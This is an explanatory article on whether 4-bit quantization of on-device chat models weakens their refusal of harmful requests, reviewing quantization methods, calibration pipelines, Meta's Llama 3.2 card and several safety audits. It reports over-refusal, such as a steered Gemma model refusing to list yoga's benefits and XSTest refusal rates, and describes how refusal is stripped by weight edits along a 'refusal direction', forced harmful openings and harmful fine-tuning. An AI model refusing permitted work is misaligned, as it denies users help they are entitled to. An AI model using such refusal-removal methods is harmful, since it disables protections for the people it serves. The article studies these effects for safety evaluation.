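# Does post-training quantization weaken refusal in on-device language models, and should validation before release test for it?

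## What happens to a chat model when it is converted for a phone or laptop?

Post-training quantization (PTQ) shrinks a trained neural network by storing its numbers in fewer bits, without further training. Most chat models reach phones and laptops this way. A developer trains and tests a model at 16 bits per number, and then the developer, or often a third party running a single command, makes a copy at about 4 bits. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that the copy takes up about a quarter of the space and is nearly as capable, and that people usually check only its capability.

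Developers also train chat models to decline some requests, such as a request for help with a burglary. They measure this refusal on the 16-bit model, the *original*, but people run a *build*, a particular converted copy made with a given quantizer, format and settings. Rounding changes nearly every number in the model, so a build may not refuse the same requests as its original. Published studies disagree about how often the two differ and whether builds refuse more or fewer requests.

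### How a model learns to refuse

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. After pre-training on web text, it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two such base models the 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B for 85.4%. The chat versions of these models did so for 0% and 2.1%, respectively.

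Two kinds of training account for most of that gap. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model requests paired with good replies, including refusals, and raises the probability of those replies token by token. Preference training comes next and relies on comparisons between replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the model write its own replies and rewards those that a scoring model, fitted to human judgments, rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies without a scoring model, making the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely.

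The same weights produce the model's refusals, grammar and arithmetic, because neither method adds a separate filter. Conversion rounds all of those weights.

### Rounding the weights

A chat model with three billion weights, roughly the size Kaya tested, fills 6 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. The README of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, lists two commands for the usual conversion. The first packs the downloaded weights into a 16-bit file in the GGUF format, and the second rewrites that file at about 4 bits per weight. In this basic form, neither command runs the model on any prompts.

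The rewriting rests on a formula that Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out for image models on phones. In the notation of Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, a weight w becomes a b-bit integer q, and the device later turns q back into an approximate weight ŵ:

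q = clamp(round(w / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

ŵ = s × (q − z)

The scale s is the step between neighbouring values that the format can represent. The zero point z is the integer that represents exactly zero. Clamping sets any value outside the format's range to the nearest end of that range.

Many quantizers use a simpler symmetric version, with z = 0 and signed integers. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, set its scale to the largest absolute value divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. At 4 bits the divisor is 7, and the integers run from −7 to 7. Suppose four weights are 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04. The largest is 0.70 in absolute value, so the scale is 0.1, and the weights become 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0. Now put a fifth weight of 2.8 beside them. The scale rises to 0.4, and the same four weights come out quite differently:

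| Weight | Symmetric, scale 0.1 | Symmetric, with 2.8 present, scale 0.4 | With a zero point, without 2.8, scale 0.069 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| −0.70 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.69 |
| 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The outlier raises the total absolute error on the four weights from 0.09 to 0.33. A layer multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products, so these errors reach its output. With every input equal to 1, the four original weights sum to −0.21. After rounding, they sum to −0.30, or to −0.40 on the coarser grid. The next layer then uses the inaccurate sum.

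A quantizer could instead clip the outlier, storing 2.8 as a much smaller number to keep the grid fine for neighbouring weights. Nagel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between clipping error and rounding error. A larger scale reduces clipping but widens the grid's steps, and rounding can move a weight by up to half a step.

The last column of the table uses the full formula, with the grid stretched from the smallest weight to the largest. With the same weights and number of bits, it rounds 0.04 up to 0.07, while the symmetric grid rounds it to 0. Two "4-bit" builds of one model can easily differ like this in millions of individual weights. Zero points usually fit the weights more closely, but *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) shows that using one for weights adds a calculation at run time on integer hardware, and recommends symmetric scales for weights for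 that reason.

To contain outliers, converters give each small *group* of weights its own scale. The default in mlx-lm, a library for Apple computers, is a group of 64. A weight of 2.8 then spoils the grid for 63 neighbours and not for a whole matrix. The scales take up room themselves, so people compare formats by *bits per weight*, the average storage per weight with the scales included. A 4-bit format with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights uses 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight. Halve the groups and it uses 5. Kaya reports the following figures, from which the file sizes follow by multiplication:

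| Format | Bits per weight | Size at 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16 | 6.0 GB |
| 8-bit, groups of 64 | 8.50 | 3.2 GB |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 1.9 GB |
| llama.cpp's Q4_K_M | 5.00 | 1.9 GB |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 1.7 GB |
| MXFP4 (4-bit floating point) | 4.25 | 1.6 GB |

### Weights, activations and the attention cache

When a model runs, it uses its weights to compute *activations*, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer and change with every prompt. *Weight-only quantization* leaves activations in higher precision. The device stores 4-bit weights, expands them just before each multiplication, and does the arithmetic in 16-bit floating point.

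Quantizing the weights suits laptops because memory is the bottleneck there. To produce one token, the processor has to fetch essentially every weight and does little work with each. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, measured memory traffic for Llama-2-7B on a desktop graphics card and found that weights accounted for orders of magnitude more of it than activations. Smaller weights therefore mean faster replies as well as smaller files. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs*, ran models on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Qwen2.5-3B generated tokens 68% more slowly at 16 bits than in llama.cpp's 2-bit format. The 7B model needed 7.3 GB at 8 bits and 2.4 GB at 2 bits.

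Phones often have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip that gets its speed from multiplying integers, and here rounding the weights is not enough. Nagel and colleagues write the quantized version of a layer's sum as

Σ w x ≈ s_w × s_x × Σ w_int x_int

where s_w and s_x are the scales of the weights and the activations. The sum on the right contains only integers, so the chip can run it on its fast circuits and apply the two scales once at the end. If the activations x stay in floating point, that shortcut is gone. Integer hardware therefore requires *activation quantization*.

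Activations are harder to round than weights. Xiao and colleagues found that a few activation channels carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. When all channels share one scale, most of the others are left with two or three usable levels out of the 256 that 8 bits allow. When the team rounded the activations of OPT-66B to 8 bits with one scale per tensor (a whole array of values), average accuracy on four tasks fell from 69.5% to 33.1%. With a separate scale for each channel, accuracy was 69.4%, but fast integer routines cannot apply a different scale to each activation channel.

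Phone NPUs narrow the options further. According to *EdgeFlow* (2026), they support only one scale per tensor for activations and one per output channel for weights, and the weights must be symmetric, which rules out the small asymmetric blocks that AWQ uses. They are also better suited to *static* scales, which the converter sets in advance from a *calibration set* of sample text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Quant.npu* that finding a tensor's maximum while the model runs would take at least seven vector instruction cycles for just 128 values. However, *Quant.npu* also reports that the coarse scales suited to NPUs cause a 7.2% loss of accuracy on SmolLM2-1.7B compared with finer blocks.

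*Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) shows how coarse activation quantization can be. In the GENIE runtime for Qualcomm chips, an activation array of 128 by 2,048 shares one scale and one offset, so a single extreme value can set the step size for all 262,144 numbers. GENIE uses 16-bit integers for activations, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The usual label "W4A16", meaning 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, doesn't distinguish integers from floating-point numbers. Lin and colleagues use it for a format that keeps activations in floating point, whereas GENIE's format rounds them to integers.

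Third, a converter can round the *KV cache*. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, computes a "key" and a "value" for every token, and the device stores them in this cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. For Llama 3.1 70B with 4-bit weights, *Open-TQ-Metal* (2026) reports 39.1 GB for the weights and another 40 GB for a 16-bit cache of 128,000 tokens. The cache takes little memory in a short chat on a phone, but with long documents it can take about as much as the model itself. Existing methods round the cache to between 2 and 4 bits, so each new token depends on rounded keys and values for all earlier tokens, including those in any system prompt and the request itself.

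### How quantizers choose the stored values

The worked example uses *round-to-nearest*, which sets the scale from the extreme values in each group of weights and then moves every weight to the closest point on the grid. It needs no sample text.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) tries to preserve each layer's output. It runs a calibration set through the model to collect each layer's inputs X, then looks for rounded weights Ŵ that make ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, where W is the original weights. It rounds the weights in order, adjusting the remaining weights after each one to compensate for the error. For example, suppose the weights 0.33 and 0.04 always receive equal inputs and are rounded to the nearest 0.1. Rounding 0.33 down to 0.3 loses 0.03, so GPTQ raises 0.04 to 0.07, which then rounds to 0.1 instead of the 0 that plain rounding would give.

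*AWQ*, by Lin and colleagues, is based on the observation that a weight matters more when its inputs are large. It multiplies such weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the exact product unchanged but shrinks the relative rounding error. For example, doubling the 0.04 above gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. Because its input is halved, the rounded weight then acts as 0.05. For OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, this method lowered perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 23.54 under round-to-nearest to 11.39, compared with 10.86 for the original model.

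llama.cpp's *GGUF formats* work in blocks. The simplest 4-bit one, q4_0, gives each block of 32 weights a 16-bit scale. The "k" formats, such as Q4_K_M, also round the scales themselves to save space, and spend extra bits on certain matrices. As Qwen's documentation explains, the mixture greatly reduces the error for a slight increase in bits per weight. A user can also have llama.cpp compute an "importance matrix" from sample text, which tells the quantizer which weights to treat more carefully.

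*SmoothQuant*, from Xiao and colleagues, is for integer hardware, where the activations need rounding too. It uses the same algebra as AWQ, but to shrink outliers in the activations. It divides each activation channel by a chosen factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. This makes the activations easier to round and the weights harder, which helps because the weights were easier to round to begin with.

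All five methods keep weights or layer outputs numerically close to those of the original model, but none has a term for refusal. Harmful requests can affect the result only if the calibration text happens to contain them, and round-to-nearest uses none.

*Quantization-aware training* (QAT), unlike PTQ, adjusts the model to rounding during training. Jacob and colleagues keep the weights in floating point but round them, and the activations, every time the network computes an output. The training error then includes the effects of rounding, so the updates move the weights towards values that still work well when rounded. QAT requires data and a training run, whereas Frantar and colleagues say post-training methods need a few thousand samples and a few hours. Jacob and colleagues found that plain rounding after training worked well for large image models but hurt small ones, which is a worrying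 precedent for phones because they run small models. Apple (2025) uses QAT to train the on-device model in Apple Intelligence, which has about three billion parameters and 2-bit weights. Third parties who convert a downloaded model nearly always use PTQ, since they seldom have the developer's training data or budget.

### Measuring refusal

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that a model declines. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, as labelled by a *judge*, which may be a person or another model. Qi and colleagues use ASR only for prompts that contain an attack, and call the same ratio the "harmfulness rate" when there is none. Others use ASR for both, so an ASR figure means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used.

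The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a badly damaged build can answer a harmful request with gibberish, which neither refuses nor helps. A common, simple scoring method searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without one as compliance, even if it is gibberish.

*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request. A standard test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Kaya found that even before conversion, 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B refuses 26.0% of them in whole or in part, and Llama-3.2-3B refuses 17.2%. A converted model that refuses fewer harmful requests may also refuse fewer harmless ones, so without measuring both it is hard to tell whether the model has become worse at recognising harm or just more willing to answer.

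*Perplexity* measures general language ability. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a reference text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Frantar and colleagues regard it as a very strict test of accuracy, and quantization papers lean on it heavily. The reference text is usually something like Wikipedia articles, where there is nothing to refuse.

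The *shift* is the difference in a rate between a build and its original on the same prompts, in percentage points. *Churn* is the share of those prompts whose label differs between the two. If the original and the build each fulfil 20 of 100 harmful requests, but each fulfils five that the other does not, the shift is zero and the churn is 10%.

### Where refusal sits in the 16-bit model

Refusal depends heavily on how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies on HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, which is most of the reduction that safety training had achieved.

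Conversely, forcing the first few tokens of a harmful answer onto the chat models raised the rate of harmful output from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer. The chat models' token probabilities differed from the base models' mainly at the start of a reply. The proposed explanation is that a model can avoid penalties in training just by learning to open with a refusal. It then hardly ever produces the middle of a harmful answer, so RLHF has almost nothing there to penalise.

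The depth of refusal depends on how a model was trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents its examples in stages, and measured how strongly each suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a reply. Averaged over three models, the score rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the staged version. Shallow refusal is therefore common with current methods but not inevitable, though a developer who converts someone else's model inherits its refusal depth.

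The second finding concerns the activations. At each token, the model carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its own output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the stream at the tokens just before the reply. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted:

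r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This yields one candidate for every layer and token position. The candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts is the model's *refusal direction*.

Two interventions show that the direction r causally affects refusal. The first removed the component along r from every activation x, replacing x with x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This made the models answer harmful requests. The second added r, which made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

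The removal can also be made permanent by editing the weights to W − r̂r̂ᵀW, with no further training. On the HarmBench set of harmful requests, this edit raised the ASR of Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. The ASR of Llama-2 7B reached only 22.6% with the default system prompt, but 79.9% without it. A small change to the weights can therefore remove most refusal while the model stays fluent, if the change is in the right direction. Rounding also changes the weights, but it isn't designed to target that direction.

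Later studies found more than one direction related to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two further results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

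## How do edge deployment pipelines calibrate and check a converted model?

Before release, developers could include harmful requests in the calibration text, where they would affect the rounding, or use them to test the finished build. The conversion guides for llama.cpp, ExecuTorch (PyTorch's runtime for phones) and Qualcomm's chips give worked examples of calibration and checking, but none includes a request that a chat model should refuse. Most of the examples use WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

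### Calibration text

To compute an importance matrix for llama.cpp, a user has to supply a text file, and the example in the llama.cpp documentation is WikiText's training file. The tool runs the model on this text and adds up the squares of the activations that each column of weights receives. These sums are the importance scores. vLLM, a program for serving models, has its own version of the idea, and vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* gives the quantity that its quantizer minimises when it chooses a scale:

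error = Σ importance × |Q(w) − w|^p

Here Q(w) is the rounded weight and p is an exponent. If p = 2 and rounding moves two weights by 0.04 each, importance scores of 1 and 25 make them add 0.0016 and 0.04 to the error, so the quantizer picks a scale that suits the second weight. The scores depend on the calibration text. A weight that matters mainly for harmful requests could score low on Wikipedia articles, and its rounding error would then count for less in the choice of scale.

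More calibration text of the same kind doesn't seem to help. According to the README for llama.cpp's *Perplexity* tool, a 2-bit build of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 9.75 without an importance matrix and between 8.64 and 8.68 with one, whether the matrix came from 1,000 WikiText tokens or 10 million. But the test text was also WikiText, so these scores can't show how the choice of calibration text affects a chat. Qwen advises users to pick calibration text that represents the target domain. For a public chatbot, that would presumably include some requests it should decline.

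WikiText also lacks chat formatting. The runtime wraps every message in special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction at the tokens just before the reply. When calibrating on chat transcripts, llama.cpp treats these markers as special tokens only if the user turns on the `--parse-special` option.

ExecuTorch can prepare a model for a phone's CPU without calibration text for the activations, because the runtime works out their range as the model runs, according to the ExecuTorch guide for Llama models. The route to Qualcomm's NPU does need calibration text. The example command in PyTorch's *Run Llama 3 3B Instruct on Android* supplies one WikiText sample and a request for a simple Python lesson. The settings leave the chat template off, with the comment that Llama's tokenizer has no utility for applying it. They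 also leave off SeqMSE, an optional step that would choose each layer's scales to minimise the difference between its original and quantized outputs.

An older PyTorch guide for Llama 3 8B was stricter about formatting. It required calibration data to include the template's special tokens, and its example was a short chat in which a user asks a "funny chatbot" about Facebook. Including these tokens could matter on integer hardware. If they produce larger activations than a WikiText sample does, a static scale chosen without them will clip those activations in every conversation.

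Qualcomm's own toolkit, AIMET, uses somewhat more text. Qualcomm's *Quantization recipes for LLMs* covers six small models and sets their activation scales from 20 batches of English WikiText. Meta also used WikiText for one of its phone builds of Llama 3.2. The model card (the documentation page that accompanies a release), reproduced in ModelCloud's *Llama3.2-1B-Instruct*, lists 800 samples of 2,048 tokens for SpinQuant, which rotates a layer's values to spread out the outliers before rounding. Meta then ran GPTQ on 128 samples.

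The table compares these routes and adds the check that each project documents.

| Route | Calibration text | What the quantizer minimises | Documented check |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp with importance matrix | WikiText training file | Rounding error, weighted by importance | Perplexity or KL divergence on WikiText |
| ExecuTorch, phone processor | None for activations | No search; activation ranges come from the extreme values | WikiText perplexity for base models, MMLU for chat models |
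| PyTorch guide for Qualcomm NPUs | One WikiText sample and a harmless prompt | Layer-output error, but switched off | One trial prompt |
| Qualcomm's AIMET | 20 batches of WikiText | Output error of each layer, or of each block of layers | Perplexity and MMLU |
| Meta's SpinQuant build | 800 and 128 WikiText samples | Layer-output error, in the GPTQ step | Benchmarks of general ability |

### Checks on the finished build

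By convention, llama.cpp's contributors measure perplexity on WikiText-2's test set. For a closer comparison, their tool can save the original's predictions for the whole set, which takes 37 GiB for Llama 3, and compare them with the build's. The result is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

The sum runs over every possible next token. The original model gives each token probability p, and the build gives it q. The tool averages the result over all positions in the text. An average of zero means the two models predict identically. If the original splits its probability 90% to 10% between two tokens and the build splits it 80% to 20%, the divergence is 0.037.

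llama.cpp publishes these figures for Llama 3 8B, here without an importance matrix:

| Format | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | Mean KL divergence | Same most likely token | Change in the correct token's probability, worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 15.0 | 6.23 | – | – | – |
| Q8_0 | 8.0 | 6.23 | 0.001 | 97.7% | −7 points or worse |
| Q6_K | 6.1 | 6.25 | 0.005 | 96.0% | −17 points or worse |
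| Q4_K_M | 4.6 | 6.41 | 0.031 | 91.9% | −56 points or worse |
| Q2_K | 3.0 | 9.75 | 0.445 | 71.1% | −99 points or worse |

Q4_K_M, the format that many people run at home, raises perplexity on WikiText by only 2.8%. But it changes the most likely next token at about 8% of positions, and at one position in a thousand it lowers the correct token's probability by at least 56 percentage points. In Wikipedia text, a drop that large results in one wrong word. It could do more harm in the first few tokens of a reply, because refusal depends so much on them, but WikiText contains no refusals, so testing on it can't show whether this happens.

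None of these statistics has a pass threshold. Contributors use them mainly to rank formats by how much quality each loses, and they warn that fine-tuning usually raises perplexity even when people rate the model's answers more highly. Qwen also uses WikiText in its perplexity guide, but acknowledges that the dataset is not good for evaluating instruction-tuned models.

llama.cpp's *Model Conversion Example* provides scripts for taking a model from download to publication. The user runs the original model and saves its logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities), converts the model to GGUF, and compares the converted model's logits with the saved ones. Because this comparison comes before quantization, it can catch bugs in the conversion code but not damage from rounding. After quantization, the user may check perplexity on WikiText, which the README describes as something people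 do "in some cases". A separate command uploads the file to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

ExecuTorch's developers recommend WikiText perplexity for base models and MMLU for chat models. MMLU consists of thousands of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, so it doesn't test whether a model refuses requests. For Llama 3 8B, the developers report that perplexity rose from 7.9 to 9.4 with 4-bit weights in groups of 128, and to 9.7 in groups of 256. (ExecuTorch's evaluation tool normalises by words, so these figures aren't comparable with llama.cpp's.) The 19% increase with groups of 128 didn't rule out that build, because a model of this size needs 4-bit weights to fit even on some high-end phones. To try the build on a phone, developers following the guide copy the file across and ask the model for the capital of France.

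Qualcomm calls it essential to check that a quantized model "meets acceptable thresholds", but doesn't give the thresholds. Its results suggest why a single number would be hard to choose. Before quantization, Llama 3.2 1B has a perplexity of 12.14 and an MMLU score of 46.1. With AIMET's PyTorch package, the recipe with one scale per output channel gives a perplexity of 13.67 and an MMLU score of 42.3. The recipe with smaller blocks gives a worse perplexity, 14.07, but a better MMLU score, 43.1. The package for ONNX, a common file format for models, shows the same pattern. Since these two standard measures of ability rank the builds differently, there isn't much reason to expect either one to track a third property such as refusal.

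These scores also come from a simulation of the integer arithmetic on a graphics card. The exported files need what Qualcomm describes as "non-trivial adaptation" before they run on a phone, so developers score a slightly different build from the one people use. Academic evaluations take a similar shortcut. Song and colleagues timed their llama.cpp builds on a laptop but measured their ability on a data-centre graphics card, assuming that ability doesn't depend on the platform. Their five benchmarks covered school mathematics, common sense, general knowledge, coding and truthfulness. The truthfulness benchmark comes closest to safety, but it tests whether a model repeats falsehoods, not whether it refuses requests.

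### What Meta published about its quantized Llama 3.2

A company that quantizes its own model could do better than this, since it already has the original's safety tests. Meta's Llama 3.2 is a useful example because one model card covers both the original and the low-precision builds. Meta released two phone builds for each of the 1B and 3B sizes. Both store most weights in 4 bits, in groups of 32, and round activations to 8 bits. The SpinQuant build uses ordinary PTQ with some preparation. The other, which Meta calls "QLoRA", uses QAT plus a small set of 16-bit add-on weights. For comparison, Meta also scored a plain PTQ version that it did not release.

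| Model and benchmark | Original | Plain PTQ (unreleased) | SpinQuant | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 49.3 | 43.3 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| 1B, IFEval (following instructions) | 59.5 | 51.5 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| 1B, BFCL V2 (using software tools) | 25.7 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| 3B, MMLU | 63.4 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| 3B, IFEval | 77.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| 3B, BFCL V2 | 67.0 | 53.4 | 60.1 | 63.5 |

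This is more than most third-party converters could offer, and it shows how unevenly rounding can affect a model. The 1B SpinQuant build loses two points on MMLU, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the loss of nearly ten points on tool use, more than a third of the original's score.

The card has no comparable columns for safety. In *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024), Meta writes that the builds "apply the same quality and safety requirements" as the originals and lists its access to "full evaluations, and safety" among the reasons it is well placed to release quantized models, but it gives no refusal rate or ASR. The card describes adversarial test sets and recurring red teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful output, but these descriptions don't identify the build tested. Some of the tests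 also combined a Llama model with separate safety filters, so their results would not isolate the model's own refusals.

Meta may have tested the quantized builds without publishing the results, as companies often do. Its wording about requirements suggests that some safety review of the builds took place, but it could also mean only that they inherited the original's training data and policies. An outsider can't tell which, and can't calculate a shift without separate results for the build and the original.

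For the QLoRA build, the original model's results would be weak evidence about refusal even if Meta had published them in full. According to the model card, Meta started from a checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning, ran another full round of fine-tuning with simulated rounding, trained the add-on weights and then applied DPO. The build used the same training data as the original but went through its own preference training, which does much to shape refusal. It could therefore refuse more or less often than the original for reasons that have little to do with precision.

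Meta tested whether the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 would help someone plan an attack with chemical or biological weapons, and judged that the results also applied to the smaller, less capable 1B and 3B models. That reasoning is sound for knowledge, since a smaller or more coarsely rounded model is unlikely to contain more information about weapons than a large one. But it doesn't apply to refusal, because a small model can easily refuse less often than a large one. Meta warns in the model card that systems built on smaller models will have "a different alignment profile". It leaves developers to make sure that their own system is safe, and recommends adding a light filter such as Llama Guard 3-1B, a separate model that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

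### Builds by third parties

Many of the converted models that people run were made by someone other than the model's developer or the chip maker. Meta said it released its own conversions partly because home-made ones were popular, and noted that those often lose some accuracy. GGUF-my-repo, a free page on Hugging Face that the llama.cpp project recommends, lets anyone quantize a model "without any setup". The resulting files work in llama.cpp and in programs built on it, including the popular Ollama.

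A single model can be converted into many different builds. llama.cpp's scores for Llama 3 8B alone cover 27 low-precision formats, some with several importance matrices, and each combination rounds the weights differently. A developer could test a few popular formats before release, but not every copy that other people will make later. For most of those copies, the person who ran the conversion is the first who can compare the build with its original.

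Users may not realise this, because converters tend to copy the original documentation along with the weights. ModelCloud's page for Llama 3.2 1B reproduces Meta's text, including the sentences in which "we" conducted red teaming. When a converter attaches the same card to a new 4-bit file, the card's safety section describes work that someone else did on another build. Other listings concentrate on speed. Qualcomm's *Llama-v3.2-1B-Instruct* offers the company's own conversion, which mixes 4-bit and 8-bit weights, for uses such as dialogue and customer support. It lists the response rate first among the technical details.

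Meta's licence for *Llama-3.2-1B* also doesn't require anyone to test a modified model or say how it differs from the original. Anyone may modify and redistribute the model if they include a copy of the licence and an attribution notice, display "Built with Llama" and follow the acceptable use policy. That policy forbids people to "intentionally circumvent or remove" safety measures, but someone who weakens refusal by accident, with a standard command and a file of Wikipedia articles, has not obviously broken that rule. The licence makes them solely responsible for deciding whether the copy is fit to pass on.

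## Do models refuse less after their weights are quantized?

Some models refuse less after quantization, but most of the audited 4-bit builds refuse English requests about as often as their originals, and some refuse more often. The most alarming figures usually come from builds that the converter also fine-tuned, or that produced gibberish the judge counted as compliance. Evidence of a real loss is stronger for requests in Korean and Arabic, and for one small model that was already poor at refusing before conversion.

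Audits since 2024 have produced conflicting results. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reviews the early ones. Kumar and colleagues found that heavy quantization made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal), while moderate quantization could make them more resistant. Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantized models resisted attacks developed on other models better, but direct attacks worse. Hong and colleagues studied trustworthiness more broadly and reported that Llama-2 models kept or improved their fairness scores at 4 bits.

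### Five audits side by side

Two later audits reach nearly opposite conclusions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, concluded that every quantization technique they tested weakened safety. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, call ordinary quantization "usually safety-neutral". They tested nine chat models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and had six other models judge about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate fell or stayed the same for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

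Al Hakim and colleagues ran their own tests in three languages. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, compared larger models with ones small enough for phones. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested two small models from the newer Qwen3 family. AdvBench, MultiJail and SORRY-Bench in the table are public sets of requests, most of which a model should refuse.

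| Audit | Models | Builds | Requests | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B | AWQ, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, at 8 and 4 bits | AdvBench | ASR as defined in earlier jailbreak research | Llama-2's ASR rose from 0.3% to 16.9% or more at 4 bits |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine, from six families | GPTQ at 8 bits, AWQ at 4 bits | About 2,000 replies per configuration | Six models | At 4 bits, ASR fell or held for seven of nine |
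| Al Hakim and colleagues | Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits, three 8-bit formats | MultiJail, plus three English sets | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for MultiJail | 4-bit builds gave fewer safe replies in Korean and Arabic, with little change in English |
| Li and colleagues | Six, from 1B to 8B | bitsandbytes at 8 and 4 bits | 100 harmful prompts | Keyword search | 4-bit builds lost 2 to 10 refusals each |
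| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B | 8-bit, AWQ and a second 4-bit format | SORRY-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Compliance moved by −3.7 to +4.3 points for the 4B model, and by up to +20.9 for the 1.7B |

The figures in the last column can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. Some of these audits count harmful replies, others count safe ones, and Li and colleagues count the refusals that a build loses without subtracting the ones it gains.

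The widest published comparison is also inconclusive. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) used a model to score 66 quantized variants and checked its judgments against human labels. According to Kaya's summary, no quantization method was consistently the safest. Al Hakim and colleagues add that, in the same audit, quantization-aware training tended to weaken safety more than post-training quantization did, and that results varied more between quantizers for small models than for large ones.

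### When the converter also fine-tunes the model

The biggest losses in *Q-resafe* come from methods that train the model as well as round its weights. The paper classes AQLM as PTQ, but AQLM includes a fine-tuning step. LLM-QAT updates all of the weights, and QLoRA trains a small set of add-on weights. Chen and colleagues gave each method ten examples. These were ordinary conversations in the harmless condition and harmful instructions with compliant replies in the openly harmful one. A third condition paired non-toxic instructions with replies designed to make the model more compliant, often through role-play.

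The ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench was 0.3% at 16 bits, and these are its scores after conversion:

| Method | 8 bits, harmless examples | 4 bits, harmless examples | 4 bits, indirectly harmful | 4 bits, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

(The paper's text and its table disagree about several of these figures. For LLM-QAT with openly harmful examples, the text gives 83.7%.)

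With harmless examples, going from the original model to 8 bits adds almost 15 points or more, while going from 8 bits to 4 adds less than two in every row. Rounding to 4 bits is much coarser than rounding to 8, so if rounding were the main cause, most of the damage should appear in the second step. The training is a more likely cause. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier research in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety without quantization.

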